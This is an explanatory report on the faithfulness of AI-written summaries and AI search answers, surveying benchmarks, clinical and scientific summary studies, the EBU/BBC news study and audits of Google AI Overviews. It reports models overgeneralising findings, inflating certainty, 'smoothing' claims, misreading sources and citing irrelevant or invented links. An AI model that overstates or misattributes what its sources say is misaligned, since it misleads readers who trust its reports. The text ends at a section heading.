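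Added context seems a better explanation. A larger model knows more about an article's subject and may fill in a first name, a date or the meaning of a technical term, despite the instruction not to. A small model that copies the article's wording or stays close to it will pass. This explanation fits Ding and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and the FaithBench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both depended heavily on whether added background counted as an error. Vectara's launch results break down the rates by subject, complexity and length but not by type of error, so they can't confirm it.

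The detector may also wrongly flag good summaries from the larger models more often, if those summaries paraphrase more. For this to explain the whole gap between the two Google models, its error rate on good summaries would have to be at least ten percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for Flash-Lite, which would be a very large bias. The reported gap between GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Astra would require a difference of about six points, which is more plausible, especially if added context also explains part of the gap.

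One way to check for such a bias is to see whether small models also win under different judges. They don't on FACTS Grounding, where each company's flagship scored at least as well as a cheaper model of the same generation.

| Company | Flagship | Score | Cheaper model | Score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 69.6% | GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
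| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 54.7% | Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% |

On the FaithJudge leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same hallucination rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%. FACTS favours larger models in one respect, because it fails thin answers that Vectara's test would accept. Still, the advantage of small models seems to depend heavily on how Vectara runs its test. A low rate on Vectara's test is good evidence that a model sticks closely to a text when told to, but much weaker evidence that it will handle a difficult document better than a larger model would.

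### Long documents

When Vectara sorted its articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose from the shortest group to the longest. This is partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Under the 20% limit, a summary can be 100 words long for a 500-word article and 4,800 words long for a 24,000-word article. Detectors are also less reliable on long sources. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that models understand long documents less well, claim for claim.

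However, a fact's position in the source does seem to matter. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that models reported the beginning and end of a long input more faithfully than the middle. Someone reading a model's summary of a 60-page contract therefore has more reason to check a clause on page 30 than one on page 2.

Errors are also unevenly spread within a summary. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that unsupported claims were concentrated towards the end of long summaries. This is likely because a model produces each new word from all the text before it, so later sentences build on more of the model's own summary, including any earlier errors. A reader who can only check part of a long summary might reasonably start with the last part, although people probably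 tend to check the first few claims and then stop.

Summarising a long document section by section should help with both problems, since each section has less text in the middle and each summary is short. But somebody then has to combine the summaries, and if a model does it, the result is another summary with its own errors.

### Summaries of clinical trials

General leaderboards may understate errors in specialised work, where sources are dense with numbers and readers want interpretation. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o (a 2024 model), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the registry records of 200 completed clinical trials, 146 of them in cancer and the rest in mental health and type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote three summaries of each record, one for doctors, one for patients and one for the insurers and health systems that pay for treatment, for a total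 of 1,800. Williams told the models to write 150 to 200 words per summary, use only information from the record, and acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

A single annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects of faithfulness. The average was 2.73 for handling statistical claims and 2.29 for accuracy of numerical results, but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data. An average that low is possible only if at least 23 of the 51 summaries (45%) received a 1, meaning that the annotator saw a clear case of an unsupported claim in each. The three models had broadly similar results. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims than the others, perhaps because plain language requires more explanation.

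The 45% rate is far above the rates on Vectara's leaderboard and in an earlier medical study that Williams cites. In that study, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if errors were independent, an eight-sentence summary would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one. The two studies used different models and kinds of document. One person's reading of 51 summaries is also weak evidence for a rate of 45%, because a stricter or more lenient annotator could have reached a very different figure. It is better evidence about which errors are most common.

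Only software scored the other 1,749 summaries, so they add less evidence than one would expect from so many. Williams used a small inference model to estimate the probability that the trial record implied each sentence. The average was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the records supported very little of what the models wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the annotator's fairly good marks on most of the other aspects. On the 51 summaries scored both ways, the software's scores correlated modestly with the annotator's overall marks (0.30) and effectively not at all with the marks for unsupported claims (−0.06).

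This makes it hard to judge the remedy that Williams tested. Before each summary, the software retrieved ten related abstracts from the medical literature and added them to the prompt as background, while still telling the model to report only what was in the trial record. The average probability of support rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, that gain is statistically significant, but it is very small on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the score doesn't track unsupported claims, we also can't tell whether the abstracts made the most common error rarer or gave the models more outside material to add.

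## What do AI summaries leave out or overstate?

A summary can pass every claim check and still mislead its readers. The summary of the invented Northfield insomnia trial did so by leaving out the dropouts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, points out that a missing fact gives a detector nothing to verify.

Unlike omissions, overstatements appear in the summary's text and can be checked against the source, but they are easy to miss. A source about 120 patients doesn't strictly support a claim about patients in general. But the broader claim often uses nearly the same words as the source, so a person or a detector can easily accept it as a paraphrase.

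### How a finding grows

Suppose a paper on a new treatment reports: "In this sample, patients improved." A summariser could broaden this in four small steps:

1. "Patients improved." The reference to the sample has gone, although the past tense still suggests a particular group.
2. "Patients improve with the treatment." This is now a claim about patients in general. Linguists call such a sentence a generic. It could mean some, most or all patients, so it is hard to prove wrong.
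3. "The treatment improves patients' symptoms." The treatment has become the cause, whereas the original sentence leaves open that the patients would have recovered anyway.
4. "Doctors should offer the treatment." The finding has become advice, with nothing about side effects or alternatives.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. The original study concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. Its summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

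### How often models overgeneralise

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it contained a generic, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation, and as "restricted" if it contained none of these. They counted a model as overgeneralising when its summary had a generalised conclusion but the original text had a restricted one. They didn't assess whether the evidence would have justified the broader claim.

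The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest tested in March 2025. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarised 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded every text, and a third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95 (1 is perfect).

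Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries as for the originals, though the models differed widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
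| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to generalise. Overall, it multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this resembles the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries. A single generalised statement was enough to classify a whole text as generalised, so a longer summary had more chances to contain one.

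Some of these changes are harmless, such as a change of tense that would mislead few readers. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of one type, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. But loose paraphrasing alone should narrow conclusions at about the same rate as it broadens them. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted medical conclusions (60%) and narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalised ones (15%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 (18%) and narrowed 3 (15%), so it showed little sign of bias in either direction.

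### The comparison with human summaries

The 100 full articles also had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that medical experts write for other doctors. These human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

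This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of percentages, so it doesn't mean that models overgeneralise five times as often as people, though people often read it that way. If 30% of human summaries contained generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

The average also covers large differences between models, with odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (used through its API), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare Claude with the human writers, and it might well have done much better. The human writers were also unusually well qualified, and other writers, such as press officers, have more reason to exaggerate. The study therefore shows that three popular models did worse than specialists, not that AI exaggerates more than people in general.

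### Have newer models improved?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models generally overgeneralised more than older ones. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, producing 41 generalised summaries of the medical abstracts compared with ChatGPT-4o's 65. Claude's count rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although none of the three differed significantly from the originals across the whole analysis.

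Nobody seems to have directly replicated this finding on 2026 models, so we can't say whether the bias has shrunk. Two related studies suggest that it hasn't disappeared. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in certainty instead of scope. Five models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised, paraphrased and simplified 500 academic abstracts. A judge model then matched each claim to its counterpart in the original and compared how certain they sounded. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The imbalance was greatest for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Claude's good record on scope in 2025 may not extend to certainty. These results are provisional because Belem and colleagues had validated their judge against people only on single sentences.

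In those single-sentence tests, larger models also raised or lowered the certainty of what they rewrote. When asked to rewrite scientific findings as *New York Times* reporting, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty in 32% of cases and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. On sentences from radiology reports, however, GPT-5.4 raised certainty far more often than it lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a concern for anyone who builds summaries from other summaries.

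Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent models on reports that draw on many sources. They counted a conclusion as "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supported it but the evidence as a whole supported only a weaker or narrower claim. One common form was presenting a result from a particular experiment as a general rule. On one set of research questions, a judge model found material smoothing in 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags, so the true rates may be lower. These figures also can't be compared with those from 2025, because combining many sources is harder than summarising one paper.

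More specific instructions seem to work better than a general request for accuracy. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of its sources and told it to match its claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions with material smoothing fell from 61% to 25%. Either change alone produced a much smaller improvement.

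Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, is not a dependable way to make its summaries more faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often at 0 than at 1. These results conflict, though the two studies used different models and measured different things.

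### Counting the facts that survive

To measure omissions, researchers break the source into key facts, which are short statements of one important piece of information each. Completeness is the share of key facts that a reader could infer from the summary. A related measure, conciseness, is the share of the summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact.

For the Northfield trial, the list might be:

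- The trial had 120 adults with chronic insomnia.
- It compared an online course with a leaflet.
- People on the course fell asleep 19 minutes sooner.
- A quarter of the course group dropped out.
- The researchers called for a longer trial.

The summary "Adults with chronic insomnia fell asleep 19 minutes sooner on an online course than with a leaflet" conveys the second and third facts. It would score 100% for faithfulness, 100% for conciseness and 40% for completeness.

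*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to nine models and 225 texts, including news, medical papers and meetings. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a first list of key facts, other models removed doubtful ones, and human annotators checked the rest. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, MSumBench, with 150 documents in English and Chinese. It defined separate categories of key fact for each subject, based mostly on what human summaries tended to include. The table gives English results for leading models of the time, with faithfulness measured as the share of sentences without a factual error.

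| Benchmark | Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UniSumEval (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | 96.8% | 66.3% |
| UniSumEval (2024) | Claude 2.1 | 97.4% | 50.4% |
| MSumBench (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% |
| MSumBench (2025) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% |
| MSumBench (2025) | GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% |

Even the best of these models left out a third to a half of the key facts. On UniSumEval texts other than dialogues, average completeness fell from 67.0% for short texts to 31.7% for long ones, while faithfulness hardly changed (92.1% and 93.1%). All these models are now old. The two benchmarks used different lists, so the lower scores in 2025 don't mean that models got worse.

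A model can recognise everything that matters and still score 50%, because the summaries are too short to include every key fact. The average English summary in MSumBench was about 90 words long, and the average document had almost 18 key facts, which leaves about five words per fact. For medical papers, the averages were 60 words and 24 facts.

A summary can also score highly despite a serious omission, because every key fact counts equally. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Leaving out the Northfield dropouts lowers a summary's score no more than leaving out the number of patients. MSumBench's categories for medical papers cover findings, diseases, experiments, treatment and prevention, but none is specifically for a study's limitations, so a summary could omit the main reason to doubt a result and still score well.

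### Brevity, completeness and faithfulness

A summary that covers more of its source makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain an error. A leaderboard that counts only summaries that contain hallucinations would therefore favour a summary covering five of a source's 15 key facts over an equally careful one covering all 15, even though many readers would prefer the second.

Better models can improve on several measures at once. In UniSumEval, GPT-4 Turbo was more faithful, more complete and more concise than Llama 2 13B. But a tight word limit still forces any one model to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to cut because the main finding makes sense without them. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully account for the rise in certainty. Still, adding qualifications takes space, and Claude Sonnet 5's better-qualified reports were about 1.3 times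 as long as its originals.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether a reader can recover what is missing. They want AI tools for reading scientific literature to report how much they have left out and how easily a reader could find it. This seems sensible, but a tool would first have to detect its omissions.

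*COVERAGE-TRACE* tests whether a summary depends on a given fact. For the Northfield trial, it might edit the source to say that "a tenth" of the course group dropped out instead of "a quarter", then measure how much less probable the same summary becomes under a language model. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the dropouts and change little if it omits them. The method would correctly rank a summary that included a fact against one that omitted it about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The test used only 80 matched pairs, and someone still has to decide which facts to look for.

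*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, learns which information is important from clinicians' past summaries. It estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of a patient's record, then checks whether the model's summary covers it. Hospitals can adjust how many possible omissions it presents for review. Its weakness is that it will rate anything clinicians habitually leave out as unimportant.

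## What changes when the system must find its own sources?

The tests described so far gave the model a document. A chatbot that answers questions about the news has to search the web, choose which pages to trust, and link its claims to them. Searching generally makes answers more accurate, because the model no longer depends on what it remembers from training. Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without searching. In an outside test, about 9% of AI Overviews, the answers Gemini writes at the top of Google's search results, were wrong, although the two tests may not have used the same questions. But searching also introduces new kinds of error, and published failure rates for AI search range from one claim in nine to almost half of all answers.

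### Poor sources, misreadings and bad citations

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the invented Northfield insomnia course works. The assistant might miss the trial of the course and rely on an advertisement. It might find the trial report but swap the two groups' results. Or it might describe the trial correctly but link to an unrelated page on the hospital's website. Only the second error is a failure of summarising. In the first case, the answer may be faithful to a bad source. In the third, the answer is true, but the reader can't confirm it from the link.

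A single poor source can mislead many people. Researchers at McGill University found that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice in the last three weeks of Quebec's 2026 election campaign came from an error-filled, AI-built hobby website, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. Almost all of Quebec's newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles, so the chatbots used other sources.

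AI systems can misread a source even when they find the right page. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's own list of members, which includes Ma, but reported no record of his induction. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a subtler error found by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. When Gemini tried to calculate how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526). The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August.

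Bad citations are common too. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an answer in which Gemini attributed several claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, though none of its five links led there. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave nine links to a Belgian broadcaster in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, including one to a 2012 article on mumps. Some tools also invented web addresses, which Columbia University researchers had already found in a study reported by Fortune (2025). Few readers would notice these errors. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to its sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

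Choosing more credible sources doesn't seem to make AI summaries more faithful to them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) rated the websites that AI Overviews cite on a credibility scale from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. But a cited site's credibility had almost no correlation (0.045) with whether it supported the claims.

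### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest tests with human graders. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. (The usual figure of about 3,000 includes extra questions that some broadcasters added.)

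The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. They called a problem "significant" if, for example, it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had at least one.

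The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, which overstates the results. An answer could count towards the 45% because it gave no link or too little background, even if everything in it was true. Gemini also raised the average considerably. About 34% of the other three assistants' answers had a significant issue of any kind. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the others, and 42% of its answers had no direct link.

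The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. People who don't include that request would probably see this less often. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, so they may have been strict.

The accuracy results are more even, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in late May 2025, weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

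When journalists found a significant accuracy problem, they also recorded whether the assistant had misreported their own organisation's work while citing it, which helps to separate misreadings from the other failures. ChatGPT had done so in 61 of its 135 answers with such problems and Copilot in 77 of its 124, or 9% and 11% of all the answers each assistant gave. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while the appeal was still under way. These counts leave out misreadings of other publishers, so the full rate of serious misreading was probably higher.

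### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. DW reported that almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content in that test introduced factual errors. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

The sampling error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points either way, based on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the international study's organisers also had to set their questions further ahead, so fewer covered fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. However, the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which could have hidden some improvement.

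The evidence of better accuracy is weaker. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, showed no improvement. Presentation improved more clearly. The share of answers that confused fact with opinion fell from 12% to 3%, and nearly every answer in the second round had a link.

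Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results to the international study. The EBU said in 2025 that it hoped to keep repeating the research, but no new international round seems to have appeared. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cited the 45% figure, which describes products from mid-2025.

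A more recent test by Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, but some were out of date and some changed from one day to the next. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. Asking each question only once would not have revealed that inconsistency.

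### Google's AI Overviews

Google says AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people, many of whom never chose to use a chatbot. The AI company Oumi tested them at the request of The New York Times, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions. The newspaper's article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of answers that were correct yet contained a claim their links didn't support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

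The figures for support come from a much smaller sample than those for accuracy. In Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports that the rise from 37% to 56% is based on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could reliably collect answers and links in both rounds. A 19-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but the questions were not randomly selected. In a larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

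Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. That addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so 91% may well understate accuracy on everyday searches. The objection is weaker against the finding about links, since checking whether a page supports a claim doesn't require an answer key.

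The newspaper's article also reported an estimate by Oumi that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate seems to assume that each of Google's 5 trillion searches a year produces an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of the searches they ran, and at that rate Google would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This lower figure still assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

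Xu and colleagues used 55,393 trending searches from March and April 2026, which are closer to what people look up, though half were about sport. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews and had a judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split them into claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% (about one in nine) lacked proper support:

- 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site its sources never mentioned.
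- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, whereas its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Human annotators agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the 11% figure is still probably an overestimate. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers' software read them, so an overview could give the right temperature and still fail the check.

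### Why the figures differ so much

The studies counted different things and checked them against different evidence.

| Study | Checked against | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | The facts on the day, the links, and standards of good journalism | 45% of answers had a significant issue |
| Webb | The passages that the links pointed to | 33% of claims were unsupported |
| Xu and colleagues | The full text of the cited pages | 11% of claims were unsupported |

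The two studies of AI Overviews agree more closely than these results suggest. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. In Oumi's larger set, the same was true of 57% of correct answers. Much of the contrast between "one in nine" and "more than half" therefore arises because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of whole answers.

A threefold gap remains at the level of claims. Many AI Overview links lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims only against those passages and the page's title and address. If the supporting sentence was two paragraphs further down, the claim failed Oumi's check but would have passed Xu and colleagues'. The choice of questions and the length of the answers presumably matter too. The answers Oumi checked averaged three claims each, while those Xu and colleagues checked averaged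 13.

Unsupported claims also seem to cluster in certain overviews. If each of 13 claims in an overview had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported, but 42% were. A reader is therefore more likely to get a fully supported overview than the rate per claim implies, but some overviews are much worse than average.

These figures are not comparable with the rate of roughly one summary in ten for models that summarise a supplied document, because in those tests the checker has the same text as the model. In AI search, outsiders can see which pages the system cites but not everything it read. If a claim comes from an uncited page or from Google's own weather data, the checker records it as unsupported even though the model misread nothing.

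Conversely, an assistant can report an old article faithfully and still give a wrong answer. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing an article from 2006. To measure faithfulness separately, researchers would need a record of what the system read, or they could give the same model the same pages and check its summary against them.

### What a human comparison would add

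None of these studies had people do the same task, so we can't tell whether a 45% rate of significant issues is worse than that of a journalist with a search engine and ten minutes, or of an ordinary reader skimming the first page of results. People might also score badly under this grading, because many news articles contain few links and could fail the sourcing test even if every fact in them were right.

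The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all news organisations sometimes make the kinds of errors they found in AI answers, but point out that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. That is a good reason to hold AI companies to account, but it doesn't show whether AI systems make more errors than journalists. Comparing the two would require evidence on how often journalists misreport their sources.

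The nearest thing to a baseline is a comparison with search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did less well. Someone who believed whatever came up would probably have been better off with a chatbot. But search engines leave readers to judge the pages themselves, and a careful reader might have rejected the false ones.

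In a fair comparison, journalists and AI assistants would answer the same questions and have to cite their sources, and the journalists would have a realistic time limit. Graders would score the answers without knowing which came from people.

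## Do people summarise the same documents more faithfully than models?

The best evidence from 2026 suggests that people who take their time still summarise more faithfully than models, though not by much. In the largest recent comparison, readers who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a leading model's 66% to 90% of the time. In hospitals, doctors' summaries have also contained fewer errors than a model's, mainly because the model left more out. Evidence from three years earlier seemed to favour models.

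### Why models seemed to have caught up

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, argued that most research on new summarisation methods was no longer necessary. They collected 50 documents for each of five tasks and had two graduate students per task compare pairs of summaries. On every task, the students preferred summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human-written ones. Other annotators counted the sentences with hallucinations.

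| Task | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 |
| News summarised in another language | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

The human summaries had 108 more hallucinations in total, but 94 of these were in summaries of computer code and of groups of news articles. Most of the human errors in those two tasks were extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues had found the same pattern in the BBC's introductory sentences, and the cause is probably similar. Pu and colleagues built their datasets in the same way as older ones, which reused text already on websites, such as the bullet points that accompany Daily Mail articles. For the task in another language, the "human" summaries were Google translations that a student had corrected.

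In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge whether summaries were faithful to the article. The workers rated only 64% of the reference summaries in two standard news datasets as faithful, compared with 98% of those by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. The researchers then paid six freelance writers $4 an article to write new summaries of about 50 words, which took them 12 to 15 minutes each. The crowd workers rated 93% of these as faithful, so most of the gap between people and the model disappeared when people were specifically asked to summarise the article.

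The remaining five-point gap may be due to chance, since it comes from a sample of 100 human summaries. It may also reflect how much the model copied. The passages it copied from the article averaged 12 words, compared with two for the freelancers, and copied text is unlikely to misstate the source. In blind comparisons of equal-length summaries, readers liked the model's as much as the freelancers'.

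### The largest recent comparison

For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues collected summaries between March and May 2026 from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers to be rewritten for the public, groups of news articles (each group covering one event), recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

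For 1,820 of these sources, three raters each saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order. The models wrote five of the summaries, and the sixth was the human-written reference summary supplied with the dataset. The raters were not told that any of the summaries was written by a person. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Of the 787 people who took the qualifying test, only the 167 whose scores agreed well with an expert's became raters.

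The human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human ones on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. On the faithfulness scale, a 3 meant that a summary was mostly accurate but had one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements, and a 5 meant that every claim was accurate. Half a point is a quarter of the gap between those two scores, a much smaller difference than you might expect from a win rate of 90%.

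The win rates also combine all four qualities, but a follow-up test on 120 documents gives separate figures. The human summary beat the models on faithfulness 68% of the time and on informativeness 71%, but on coherence only 42%. It still won on faithfulness most of the time when the models' instructions changed. It won 74% of the time when the prompt was a single sentence, 65% when the models listed the main claims before writing, and 64% when they checked and revised a draft.

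The five models also judged the summaries, though none marked its own. They ranked the human summaries higher 70% to 95% of the time, even more often than people had. This result is more persuasive if models tend to favour machine-written text, as some researchers suspect. For the research papers, the models' marks also suggest that people's advantage grows with the length of the paper. Human summaries scored 0.26 points higher on faithfulness for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest third.

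Liu and colleagues asked each model to write an abstract of their own paper, and found eight errors across the five abstracts, with at least one in each. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 had. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that there were eight linguistic measures, when there were seven. One paper is only anecdotal evidence, but a reader would have no reason to doubt either statement.

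### Who wrote the "human" summaries?

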